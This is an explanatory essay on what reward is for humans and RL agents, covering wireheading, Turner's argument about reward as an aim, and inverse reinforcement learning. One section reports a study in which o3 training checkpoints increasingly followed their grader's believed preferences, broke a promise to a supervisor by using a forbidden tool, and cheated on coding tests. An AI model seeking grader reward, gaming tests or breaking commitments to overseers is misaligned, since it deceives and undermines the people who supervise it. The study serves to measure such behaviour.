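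A claim about what people aim at needs two more premises: that people are RL agents, and that RL agents aim to maximise their reward signal. If both are true, people aim to get as much innate reward signal as possible, and everything else they pursue is a means to that.

One objection is that this view reduces science and love to ways of triggering primary rewards. A nativist can soften the objection by adding to the list of primary rewards. If progress in learning is innately rewarding, as Butlin thinks it may be, a scientist can want to find things out without wanting food or sex. But people get no signal when some of their aims are achieved. A parent who buys life insurance is arranging a payment that will come after the parent has died and can no longer receive rewards. The nativist could reply that the thought of a safe family is rewarding now, and *Reward Function Design*, an essay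 on rewards for AI, argues that people can get reward just by thinking. But if the parent were aiming at that reward, a pill that made the parent believe in a non-existent policy would work as well as buying a real one.

The other objection is wireheading. If people want the signal itself, the best possible life is one spent pressing a button that produces it. But de Font-Reaulx observes that people treat this sort of behaviour, such as compulsive scrolling on a phone, as a disorder and can resist it when they reflect.

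A nativist can avoid both objections by claiming only that people learn from innate signals. This claim is easier to defend, but it leaves open what people aim at.

### Acquired ends

The goal-based view defines success as people getting what they want for its own sake, such as their children's happiness, so reward is the achievement of these ends. In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield hold a version of this view in which reward is progress towards a goal.

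They cite evidence that taxi drivers tend to go home once they have earned a fixed amount, even when customers are plentiful. In their own experiment, people stocked a virtual zoo and earned money according to whichever animal was scarcer, so two lions and six elephants earned only two units. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area involved in valuation, tracked how much a choice evened out the numbers of the two animals, regardless of the total. However, the payment rule made balance profitable, so the experiment doesn't show that people balance their own goals in the same way.

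The main difficulty for this view is a regress. If a student learns to want to be a lawyer, something must have counted as success during the learning. If it was another acquired goal, the student must have learned that goal too, which raises the same question, and if it was an innate reward, the view has become nativism.

The regress arises only if people always acquire a new goal by learning that it serves an earlier one. In McDougle and colleagues' experiment, participants adopted a goal image because someone told them to, but they may have done so to please the experimenter, which would be an earlier goal.

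De Font-Reaulx also doubts that food and a proof of the Goldbach conjecture, a claim about prime numbers, could play the same role in learning. The tongue detects sugar almost instantly, while checking a proof can take months.

### Reward as evidence

Under evidentialism, De Font-Reaulx's own view, people learn from the innate signal but aim at "basic value", a quantity that the signal is evidence about. Similarly, in depth perception, signals from the retina change a person's estimate of how far away a tree is, but the estimate is about the tree, not the retina.

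In the formal model, a hidden parameter θ fixes the basic value u_θ(s, a, s′) of taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′. The agent cannot observe θ. It observes a signal o, whose probability depends on θ, and updates its belief b with Bayes' rule:

b_new(θ) = P(o | s, a, s′, θ) × b_old(θ) / P(o | s, a, s′)

The agent then averages over the possibilities to estimate how good a state is:

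V̂(s) = Σ b(θ) V_θ(s)

Here V_θ(s) is the maximum basic value the agent could expect from state s if θ were true. Standard RL is the special case in which the signal equals the basic value.

*We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* proposes a similar idea and illustrates it with escamoles, a Mexican dish. A diner enjoys them, then learns that they are ant larvae and feels disgusted. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the diner starts out 50% confident that the dish is worth eating. If it is worth eating, it has a 90% chance of tasting good, compared with 60% if it isn't, so the good taste raises the diner's confidence to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30) = 60%. Disgust is 20% likely if the dish is worth eating and 60% likely if it isn't, so the diner's confidence then falls to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.24) = 33%.

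The diner then realizes that eating insects would feel disgusting whether or not they were worth eating, so the disgust is not evidence and the diner's confidence returns to 60%. (In the essay, the diner only partly gets over the disgust.) A signal from an electrode is not evidence either, because it would arrive whatever the basic value was. An agent that understood this would have no reason to press the button.

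Bayes' rule leads the agent to the true parameter, θ*, if its model of the problem is correct and the evidence is not systematically misleading. An agent can also do without Bayes' rule and simply put the signal into the temporal-difference update in place of r. If it stores a separate estimate for each state, its estimates still converge on the right values as long as the signal is correct on average:

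E[o | s, a, s′] = u_θ*(s, a, s′)

For a meal with a basic value of 1, signals of 0.7 and 1.3 do no lasting harm, because the errors cancel out. But if healthy eating has basic value and the signal responds to sugar instead, the agent will settle on the wrong values.

This simpler agent uses the same update as one that cares only about the signal, so we can't tell which kind of agent people are by watching them learn from ordinary rewards. The difference appears only when people know something about where a signal comes from.

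Basic value is also an obscure idea. De Font-Reaulx defines it by its role in the mind, as a quantity that regulates motivation in proportion to its size, and denies that it has to exist in the world. For example, a man called Kurt might try to maximise holiness, and a psychologist could explain everything he does even if nothing is holy. This answers the objection that evidentialism assumes objective values, but the convergence result needs a true θ*, and Kurt doesn't seem to have one. The definition also seems to fit Kurt's estimate of holiness better than holiness itself, since it is the estimate that motivates him.

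Everyday speech gives evidentialism some support. *We Don't Know Our Own Values* points out that people say things like "I thought I wanted X", as if they could be wrong about their own values. But a learner might say the same thing if its stored estimate of X's value had just dropped. Aronowitz argues in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* that neither the rewards of outcomes nor the expected values of actions fully capture what a person values.

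### Electrodes, machines and drugs

The three views make different predictions about people and animals that can get the signal without its usual cause.

| Case | Nativism | Goal-based view | Evidentialism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rat with an electrode | Presses the lever | Presses if stimulation has become an end | Presses, because it can't tell that the signal is misleading |
| Person offered harmless stimulation for life | Accepts | Declines if it would interfere with other ends | Declines, knowing where the signal comes from |
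| Person offered an addictive drug | Declines if the later losses are large enough | Declines if addiction would threaten other ends | Declines, knowing that the drug causes the signal |

Rats appear to wirehead when they can stimulate their brain's reward system directly. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* describes rats that could press a lever to stimulate their own medial forebrain bundle, a tract of nerve fibres in that system. They ran uphill over hurdles and endured electric shocks to reach the lever, and some pressed it for 24 hours or more until they dropped from exhaustion. *Dopamine and Beyond* adds that rats choose this stimulation over food and water.

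However, trial and error would produce the same behaviour. If a strong signal has always followed the lever press, the press has a high stored value, and the rat doesn't need any idea of a signal to keep pressing. The stimulation may also act on behaviour more directly. *Seeking motivation and reward* reports that stimulation makes animals explore and sniff more, and work harder for other rewards, which fits the evidence that wanting can occur without liking.

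A human patient can at least understand what an electrode does. *When “altering brain function” becomes “mind control”* describes a 1963 report from Robert Heath's group at Tulane University, which implanted electrodes in eight brain structures of a 35-year-old man and gave him a lever and a button to stimulate himself. Even if he pressed eagerly, this would not show that he would have given up the rest of his life to keep stimulating himself. The article treats the experiment as a clear example of mind control. If that is right, the current overrode the man's aims rather than satisfying them.

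In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an "experience machine" that could simulate any experience a person wanted. According to Butlin, many philosophers judge that a life in the machine would not be good. Such a life would be rich in reward if pleasure is the reward, but if pleasure is only a signal of reward, or one kind of reward among several, a very pleasant life could still be short of reward.

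Nativism says that people aim to get the most signal over a lifetime. Refusing to enter the machine would count against the idea that they work out which option will bring the most signal and then choose it. Reward could still play a part in the refusal, because people judge the machine by values they learned outside it, and the thought of leaving their friends may already be unpleasant.

Many people refuse to try an addictive drug even once because they don't want to become addicted. *Reward Function Design* explains this in RL terms: the reward function would rate taking the drug as good, but people choose plans using their learned value function, which rates it as bad.

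Some people with addictions go further by taking medication. Disulfiram makes drinking alcohol cause nausea, and naltrexone blocks the effects of opioids. The essay describes people who take these drugs as essentially editing their reward function to agree with their value function. This description is loose, at least for naltrexone, which may leave the reward function unchanged and only stop opioids from triggering it.

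A person who cared only about the reward signal might also refuse the drug. Suppose it brings a reward of 10 now and −2 in each of the next ten years. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later losses come to about −11.7, for a total of −1.7, so the person would refuse. With a discount factor of 0.5, the losses come to about −2, for a total of 8, and the person would accept. Avoiding an addictive drug is therefore good evidence of foresight, but it would show that people aim at something other than the signal only if they also refused a drug with no later losses.

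### Does reward become the aim?

Nativism assumes that an agent trained by reward will aim at reward. The AI researcher Alex Turner challenged this assumption in 2022. His argument concerns model-free methods that directly adjust the policy to make actions more likely if reward followed them.

Turner gives the example of a person who eats pizza with friends. The taste produces a reward, which strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it, such as noticing that the pizza shop is nearby and expecting to have fun. Since these thoughts are about pizza and friends, the person comes to pursue them. A person would learn to pursue reward itself mainly if they were already thinking about reward when it arrived.

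Turner makes a similar argument about an AI that puts away trash and is rewarded when a human then presses a button. The AI may eventually realise that it could press the button itself. But doing so would train it to press buttons instead of putting away trash, and since it now cares about putting away trash, it has a reason not to press the button. Turner thinks people usually avoid wireheading for the same reason. If he is right, the goal-based view can also avoid its regress, because reward could give the student an interest in law without making law a means to reward.

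Proofs that RL algorithms find the policy with the most reward typically assume that the learner keeps trying every action in every state. People don't learn this way. Many avoid cocaine, for example, without ever trying it. Selecting agents for high reward doesn't guarantee that they will aim at it either. Evolution selected our ancestors for reproductive success, but many people use contraception.

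*Two notions of a goal* agrees with Turner that agents don't typically learn to pursue reward as such, but denies that reward only shapes them. The essay distinguishes target states, such as eating an ice cream, from a success metric, the quantity an agent uses to represent a state's value. On this view, reward is a success metric but not a target state. A program can pursue fixed targets once its training has ended, but people never stop learning. They have to weigh a favourite restaurant against the chance of finding a better one, and the essay argues that this requires a common quantity to optimise.

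Estimated value could provide that common quantity even if people don't aim at reward. People also may not have a single reward function, as Butlin notes.

Planning is a more serious problem for Turner's argument. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports an objection from gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, that reward is the optimisation target for a broad range of RL algorithms. An agent that predicts the reward from each plan and chooses the plan with the highest predicted reward is an obvious candidate for aiming at reward, and people also plan.

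What such an agent pursues depends on its model of the world. If the model predicts a reward of 1 for cheese and doesn't include brains, the agent goes after cheese. If the model also includes the critic that turns cheese into a reward signal, the agent can predict that an electrode would bring more reward, and choose the electrode. Better foresight could therefore lead an agent to seek the signal instead of cheese. People may be partly protected because they judge plans by the values they already have, as they do when they refuse a drug. *Reward Function Design* warns that this protection can weaken, because continued learning tends to fit an agent's desires ever more closely to its reward function, including its errors, with wireheading as the extreme case.

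Turner has since accepted that part of his argument does not apply to language models. People care about their friends long before they hear about the brain's reward system, but a language model has already read about reward, and about AI systems that seek it, before its reinforcement learning begins. It can therefore think about reward from the start, and training can strengthen those thoughts.

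### A model that follows its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether training makes language models more sensitive to what they believe brings reward. They call a model "reward-seeking" to the extent that it represents its grader (the process that scores its work) and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Ordinary behaviour can't reveal reward-seeking when the grader rewards what the developers intend, because a model that follows the grader then behaves just like one that follows the developers.

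The researchers therefore gave two copies of each model opposite beliefs by training them on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learned that the grader prefers coding style A and that users prefer style B, and the other learned the reverse. The basic measure is

gap = rate of A when the grader prefers A − rate of A when the grader prefers B

A positive gap means that the model's behavior follows the grader's preference rather than the users'. The documents had to give users the opposite preference because a model given only the grader's preference might generalize it to users. When the researchers tried the method on models they had trained to please a particular party, it usually identified that party, but it was less reliable for the model trained to please users.

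They then tested four checkpoints (saved versions) from one training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in favour of the grader grew during training, though the growth was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others. Gaps between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less.

In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but needed the tool to complete its task. The documents said either that the grader rewarded completing tasks and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse.

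| Checkpoint | Broke promise: grader rewards completion | Broke promise: grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

By the late checkpoint, whether the model kept its promise depended largely on what it believed the grader wanted. Models that had learned to cheat on coding tests also sided with the grader more than the original models did. On one measure, the average gap rose from 33 to 86 points for one model, but only from 2 to 15 for another.

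This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to its grader's preferences, and it weakens the case for expecting trained models not to aim at reward. But it doesn't directly test Turner's claim. Højmark and colleagues accept that their measure can't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that wants it for another purpose, such as avoiding modification. The trend also comes from one training run, mostly on short programming tasks.

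The result provides little evidence about whether people aim at their own reward signal. The closest human equivalent to the grader is an examiner or employer. A student who writes what the examiner likes is pursuing marks, which are at most a secondary reward, rather than the signal in their own brain. People also start learning from that signal years before anyone can tell them it exists.

Researchers could test whether people aim at their brain's reward signal by telling one group that drink A produces a stronger signal and drink B is better for their health, and telling another group the reverse. If the drinks taste the same, people who aim at the signal should choose whichever drink they believe produces the stronger one.

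## Inferring a reward function from behaviour

Inferring a reward function from behaviour requires no access to the agent's brain. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) set out the standard form of the inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) problem. The observer knows the environment (its states, actions, transition function and discount factor) and the agent's policy, and must find a reward function for which that policy is optimal. Ng and Russell wanted to find out what animals and other natural systems optimise, and to help machines learn from experts. In the driving example from The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, a programmer writing the reward by hand would have to decide exactly how much more pedestrians matter than stop signs.

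*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how economists were already working on a very similar problem. They wanted to predict how people would respond to untried policies. For example, one team inferred Danes' preferences about cars from their choices under one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, then simulated what would happen if the tax fell. The team could not have predicted this from past behaviour alone, because the tax had hardly ever changed.

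### Working backwards from a policy

Suppose the reward depends only on the state. Ng and Russell proved that a policy is optimal if and only if, for every alternative action a,

(P* − Pₐ)(I − γP*)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here R is the list of rewards, one for each state. P* is the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the observed policy, Pₐ is the same table for action a, and I is the identity matrix. The list of state values is (I − γP*)⁻¹R. The condition therefore means that, in every state, the average value of the next state is at least as high under the observed action as under any other action.

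Suppose a mouse is in a corridor with three squares. At each step it tries to go left or right, and it stays put if it tries to go past either end. It always tries to go right. Suppose also that γ is 0.5 and the observer guesses that each step spent at the right end brings a reward of 1. From left to right, the squares then have values of 0.5, 1 and 2. Going right always leads to a more valuable square than going left, so the guess is consistent with the mouse's behaviour.

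But many other guesses also pass. Rewards of −1, −1 and 0 describe a mouse that dislikes every square except the last, and it would behave identically. A reward of zero everywhere passes too, because every policy then earns the same total and is therefore optimal.

Ng and Russell used two rules of thumb to choose among the candidate reward functions. The observed action should beat the next-best action by as much as possible, within a limit on the size of the rewards, and the rewards should be small, which tends to leave most of them at zero. An adjustable penalty sets how much the second rule counts. In the corridor, if rewards must lie between −1 and 1, the same mouse behaviour leads to different rewards depending on the penalty. A penalty of 0 gives rewards of −1, −1 and 1. A penalty of 1.2 gives 0, 0 and 1, which is probably what most people would guess, and a penalty of 1.6 gives zero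 everywhere.

### Choices with noise

A single wrong turn would make the true reward function fail Ng and Russell's condition. Most later methods therefore assume that people usually, but not always, choose the better action. The standard formula is the Boltzmann or softmax rule:

P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/σ)

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, the sum runs over all available actions, and σ sets the amount of noise. From the middle of the corridor, going right is worth 1 and going left is worth 0.25. The mouse goes right 82% of the time if σ is 0.5, and almost always if σ is 0.1.

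The likelihood of a reward function R is the probability that someone with that reward function would have made all the observed choices:

L(R) = P(a₁ | s₁) × P(a₂ | s₂) × P(a₃ | s₃) × …

An observer can pick the reward function that makes the observed behaviour most likely. Ramachandran and Amir instead combined the likelihood of the behaviour with prior knowledge to give every reward function a probability, which shows how uncertain the observer should be.

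Researchers disagree about what the noise represents. Ramachandran and Amir's method treats an unlikely choice as a mistake. In the economists' models, the person made the best choice but had a reason that the observer couldn't see. If a commuter takes the slower train one day in ten, she may have made a mistake or may have wanted to sit with a friend. The two approaches use nearly the same formula, so her choices alone are weak evidence for either one.

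Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reached a similar formula by another route. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as a road's length or steepness. The model must match the person's average total for each feature, and of all the policies that do, it uses the most random one, because that policy assumes the least beyond the data. If actions have certain outcomes and there is no discounting, the probability of a whole path is

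P(path) = exp(reward of path) / Σ exp(reward of each possible path)

Maximum entropy can give different probabilities from applying the Boltzmann rule one step at a time. Suppose a walker can go left along a single path or go right, where the way soon splits into two, and all three paths bring the same reward. The step-by-step rule gives the left path a probability of 50% and the other two 25% each, while maximum entropy gives each path a probability of one third.

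Ziebart and colleagues applied their method to the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to fit 360 million parameters, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%. So an inferred reward can be useful whether or not it matches anything in a driver's mind.

### One algorithm, step by step

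Suppose a woman can walk to work through a park or along an equally long main road, and she takes the park on eight days out of ten. The only feature is whether a route goes through the park, and θ is the weight she puts on it. With σ set to 1, the maximum-entropy algorithm runs as follows.

1. Start with a guess, such as θ = 0.
2. Work backwards from the end of the journey to find the value of each action, and turn the values into choice probabilities.
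3. Work forwards from the start to find how often someone with those probabilities would use the park.
4. Subtract that figure from the observed share, multiply the gap by a step size (here 2), and add the result to θ.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the gap is close to zero.

| Round | Weight θ | Predicted share of park walks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 65% | 0.15 |
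| 3 | 0.91 | 71% | 0.09 |
| 4 | 1.08 | 75% | 0.05 |
| Final | 1.39 | 80% | 0 |

The gap is also the slope of the average log-likelihood, so closing it gives the reward function with the highest likelihood. The basic algorithm would be slow in a real city because it would have to repeat steps 2 and 3 for thousands of junctions in every round.

The final weight only has meaning relative to the noise. If σ were 2, a weight of 2.77 would produce the same walks. The observer can't tell a mild preference that the woman follows fairly consistently from a strong one that she follows carelessly.

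### Rewards that behaviour can't tell apart

Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, and so does adding the same amount to every reward in the corridor. These changes are mostly harmless because they preserve the order of the agent's preferences. Potential-based shaping is more troublesome, because it can make quite different moves look rewarding. It assigns any number Φ, called a potential, to each state and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ to

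r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the corridor, let the middle square have a potential of 2 and the ends 0. We calculate the value of each move by assuming that the mouse goes right from then on.

| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward | Original value | Shaped value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left end, try left | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Left end, try right | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Middle, try left | 0 | −2 | 0.25 | −1.75 |
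| Middle, try right | 0 | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| Right end, try left | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Right end, try right | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Going right is still the mouse's best policy under the shaped rewards, even though they seem to describe a mouse that loves entering the middle and hates leaving it. Entering the middle adds 0.5 × 2 = 1, but leaving subtracts 2 on the next step, which is worth 1 after discounting, so the two cancel. In each square, the difference in value between going left and going right is also unchanged, so a noisy mouse, whose choices depend only on those differences, would behave the same way too.

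The two reward functions can favour different behaviour when the environment changes. Suppose someone closes a door beside the mouse when it is at the right end, so that it stays there whatever it tries. The original rewards give 1 for trying either direction, but the shaped rewards give 2 for trying left, so under them the mouse should push at the door for ever. This happens because the table bases each reward on what the mouse tries to do. If the observer based it on where the mouse ends up, the shaping would still cancel out.

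Rawat and Rust describe a similar problem in a simulated four-legged ant. A program that had learned to imitate walking failed completely when researchers disabled two of the ant's legs. A method that separated the underlying reward from the shaping let the ant find a new way to crawl. The proof that this method finds the right reward assumes that actions have deterministic outcomes and that reward depends only on the state, conditions that human choices rarely meet.

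Recent work describes the ambiguity exactly for agents that choose by the softmax rule and account for their own future noise. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives a theorem that behaviour determines the reward only up to a potential for each state. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) likewise states that every reward function producing the same behaviour differs from the true one in this way. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to much more general sets of states and actions, including continuous ones, and adds that behaviour gives no information about the rewards of situations the agent never reaches.

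A formula in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) generates all the candidates. With σ at 1 and time left out of the notation, it is

r(s, a) = log P(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

For any values V the observer chooses, the formula gives the one reward function that fits both those values and the behaviour. The corridor has six unknown rewards, one for each action in each square. Behaviour determines only three numbers, the differences between left and right, and leaves the other three free.

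The simplest choice is V = 0 everywhere, which makes the reward the logarithm of the choice probability. For the woman walking to work, this gives −0.22 for the park and −1.61 for the road. They differ by 1.39, the weight that the algorithm found. But this reward function is misleading when choices have long-term consequences. It counts the future benefits of an action as though the action itself were rewarding, so a student who revises for an exam would seem to enjoy revision.

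To get a single answer, researchers add a condition. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* uses a normalisation to choose one of the candidate reward functions, and *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* explores the assumption that the reward has a simple structure, such as few non-zero entries. The resulting answer is correct only if the condition is true of the person. Rawat and Rust add that some predictions about new circumstances are the same for every candidate, so an observer doesn't always need to know which one is right.

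### What people want and how they plan

These results assume that the observer knows how the agent plans. In 2018, Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what behaviour reveals without that assumption. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which is any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the person's intelligence, biases and mistakes. The observer knows only the resulting policy π:

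p(R) = π

Their basic theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to π. One such planner returns π whatever the reward. So behaviour alone can't rule out any reward function.

Suppose a man buys a lottery ticket every week. Three extreme explanations fit this and everything else he does.

| Planner | Reward function | What this says about the man |
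|---|---|---|
| Picks the action with the most immediate reward | 1 for whatever he does, 0 for anything else | He wants exactly what he does |
| Picks the action with the least immediate reward | −1 for whatever he does, 0 for anything else | He hates what he does and always picks the worst option |
| Follows a fixed habit and ignores reward | 0 for everything | He wants nothing, like the clockwork mouse |

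Watching him for longer wouldn't help, because the theorem already assumes the observer knows what he would do in every situation, and all three explanations predict this perfectly. An assistant that tried to serve him could therefore go badly wrong. Whatever it did, its loss would be at least half of the largest possible loss under some reward function consistent with his behaviour.

Scientists usually resolve such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Mindermann and Armstrong argue that this fails here. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. If a planner and reward function fit the man, running the planner on the reward function generates his policy, so no explanation can be much shorter than the policy. But a few extra lines of code turn the policy into any of the explanations in the table, so these are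 all among the shortest available.

A realistic explanation probably needs a longer program, because it also has to specify how far each choice departs from what the man wants. People's biases are complicated. In an experiment that Mindermann and Armstrong cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was larger for chocolate than for wine. An account of what people want would need to separate out and measure such effects.

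That last step is a conjecture, and a defender of simplicity could reject it. The shortest way to write down everything a person would do may well be to write down what they want and how they plan. In that case the realistic explanation would be about as short as the absurd ones. But simplicity would still not settle the matter, because the observer can always reverse the sign of the reward and have the planner reverse it back:

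(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

If the realistic explanation of a man's behaviour is that he wants to be rich but misjudges the odds, the reversed explanation is that he wants to be poor but pursues poverty so badly that he acts just like someone who wants to be rich. A program expressing the reversed explanation is barely longer, because it only reverses two signs. Mindermann and Armstrong acknowledge that one could design a programming language in which the realistic explanation is the shortest, but choosing that language would require already knowing which explanation is right.

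The theorem is about behaviour, so brain recordings could still help. But someone would have to decide which signals represent what the man wants.

### Assumptions, other environments and other evidence

People often agree when they judge what someone else wants. Mindermann and Armstrong take this as a sign that people share assumptions, not drawn from observation alone, about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions.

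The softmax rule makes one such assumption, that people choose better options more often than worse ones, which rules out the perverse planner. But it treats mistakes as random, and a mistake someone makes every week doesn't look random, so the observer may conclude that the lottery player likes losing money. Some researchers therefore infer particular biases, such as short-sightedness, together with the preferences. *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) studies how robust the inferred reward is when the model of the person is wrong.

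Observing the same agent under different conditions is a good way to resolve the ambiguity that shaping creates. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved in 2021 that, for softmax agents, an observer can recover the reward function, up to a constant, from behaviour in two sufficiently different environments or under two different discount factors. Suppose, for example, that the mouse at the right end of the corridor becomes less patient and γ falls from 0.5 to 0.2. Under the original rewards, staying there is worth 1.25 and leaving for one step is worth 1.05, so the mouse stays. Under the shaped rewards, staying is still worth 1.25, but running back and forth between the right end and the middle is worth 1.67, so the mouse runs. An observer could therefore tell which reward function is wrong by watching whether the impatient mouse stays.

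It is hard to be sure that only a person's patience or surroundings have changed. Observing behaviour in more environments also doesn't solve the problem of the unknown planner, because a reversed planner with a reversed reward behaves just like the original pair in every environment.

Knowing one of the rewards independently can also help. In a study of serialised fiction that Rawat and Rust describe, readers could stop after any episode, and the researchers set the reward for stopping at 0. This let them separate the enjoyment of an episode from the hope that the story would get better. But if the assumed reward is wrong, the model can still fit every choice perfectly while getting the other rewards wrong.

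Sometimes the reward is obvious, and researchers need to infer what people believe. Rawat and Rust mention a study of professional tennis players that assumed a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. The researchers could then infer from the players' choice of serve how likely the players thought each serve was to succeed. Without such an assumption, a player who likes a serve could be indistinguishable from one who is overconfident in it.

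The observer could also ask people what they want. But speech is behaviour too, and interpreting it requires assuming that people are honest and know what they want. Mindermann and Armstrong cite evidence that the order of questions can change how people describe their own values. Asking is still very useful if one accepts that people mostly mean what they say, an assumption much easier to defend than the claim that all their choices are good. Cooperative IRL, a proposal for AI systems, goes further by having the person actively help the machine learn.

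### How people read each other's goals

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, used the mathematics of IRL as a theory of how people understand one another. On their account, an observer imagines how a roughly rational agent would pursue each possible goal, and then applies Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

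Suppose an agent walks around a wall that has a gap in it. If it were heading for goal A, it would go around 40% of the time, because that route is efficient. If it were heading for goal B, it would go around only 20% of the time, because the gap would be quicker. If the two goals were equally likely before the agent moved, A is now twice as likely as B.

Baker and colleagues tested the theory on 16 people, who watched a dot move through simple mazes containing three marked goals. They told the participants that the dots were intelligent aliens, each heading for one of the goals. Each animation stopped before the alien arrived, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. The 99 animations varied the path, the position of one goal and whether the wall had a gap. In a second experiment, another 16 people saw a longer stretch of each path and judged which goal the alien had in mind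 at an earlier point.

The researchers compared the average ratings with four models. The first three work backwards from a planner that uses the softmax rule, and the fourth is a shortcut that uses only the latest move. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect fit.

| Model of the alien | Correlation, judging as it moves | Correlation, judging afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Has one fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 |
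| May stop somewhere on the way to its goal | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| May change its goal | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Wants whatever it last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The model with changing goals fits very well, but the short cut fits almost as well in the first experiment, so the high correlation isn't strong evidence by itself. Animations in which the latest move fitted A and B equally well are more informative. When the alien had earlier gone around the wall instead of through the gap, participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B. The short cut gave them about equal probabilities because it didn't take the detour into account. People therefore seem to consider what the alien could have done earlier but didn't, as the theory requires.

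The fit is to averages across participants, so individuals may have reasoned in different ways. The mazes were also much simpler than ordinary life, and their possible goals were marked with letters.

The participants didn't have to solve Mindermann and Armstrong's problem, because the instructions gave them most of the answer. An alien that always walked towards what it most wanted to avoid would have left the same trail, but the participants had no reason to consider that possibility. Baker and colleagues cite studies in which even babies between six and 12 months old, after watching simple shapes move towards a goal, seemed to expect them to take the most efficient route, even when the obstacles had changed.

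## Where inferred reward and received reward differ

People who watched the alien in Baker and colleagues' mazes could misjudge its goal, but the alien was only a moving dot and had no reward signal to misjudge. Past reward signals do shape a person's choices, and a reward function fitted to explain those choices need not match the signals.

| | Received reward | Inferred reward |
|---|---|---|
| What it is a property of | The learner: a signal in the nervous system and the process that computes it | A pattern of choices, read with the observer's assumptions about how the agent chooses |
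| Who has access to it | The learning mechanism directly; researchers through recordings and changes in behaviour | Anyone with the behavioural data and a model; the agent may know nothing about it |
| When it exists | When something produces the signal | Once an observer fits it, even for outcomes that have never happened |
| What would make a claim about it false | Changing the signal makes no difference to later learning | The agent's choices differ from those the function predicts |

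Inferred reward and received reward can each exist without the other. A patient who eats a set hospital meal receives a reward from it but makes no choice from which an observer could infer that reward.

For inferred and received reward to agree, the person must have finished learning, so that their estimates match the rewards they would get, even from options they usually pass over. They must also have correct beliefs about how the world works, or the observer must know their mistakes. The observer needs a correct model of how the person turns values into choices, and those choices must be directed at the received reward. Even then, the same behaviour can fit more than one reward function, including some that differ only by shaping.

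### Two dishes

A diner would get a reward of 1 from dish A and 3 from dish B, but has only ever tried A. The diner's estimates are 1 for A and 0 for B. Under the Boltzmann rule with σ at 1, the chance of ordering A is

P(A) = exp(1) / (exp(1) + exp(0)) = 73%

B is better by 2, but an observer who assumes that the diner knows both dishes infers from the 73% that A is better by 1. Watching a thousand diners in the same position would only make the observer more confident in the wrong answer.

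The error shrinks as the diner learns. With a learning rate of 0.5, it goes as follows.

| Times the diner has tried B | Estimate for B | Chance of ordering A | What the observer infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 73% | A better by 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 38% | B better by 0.5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 22% | B better by 1.25 |
| Many | 3 | 12% | B better by 2 |

How long this takes depends on how consistent the diner is. If σ is 0.2 instead of 1, the diner orders A more than 99% of the time and takes an average of about 150 visits to first try B. The person who has learned least can therefore behave most consistently, even though consistent behaviour looks like the best evidence of a preference.

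An observer who models the learning can do better. The first taste raises the estimate for B by 0.5 × (3 − 0) = 1.5, and the diner's orders shift accordingly. A reward of 6 with a learning rate of 0.25 would produce the same shift, but the second taste would then raise the estimate to 2.625 instead of 2.25. So an observer can estimate received reward from behaviour alone if they watch the person while the person is still learning and model that learning correctly.

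### The wrong model of the person

An accurate model of how people's preferences relate to their behaviour is hard to find. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* lists the usual assumptions as optimal choice, the Boltzmann rule and a version of maximum entropy, and notes that the real relationship is much more complex than any of them. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) concludes that even a very mild error in the model can cause a very large error in the inferred reward.

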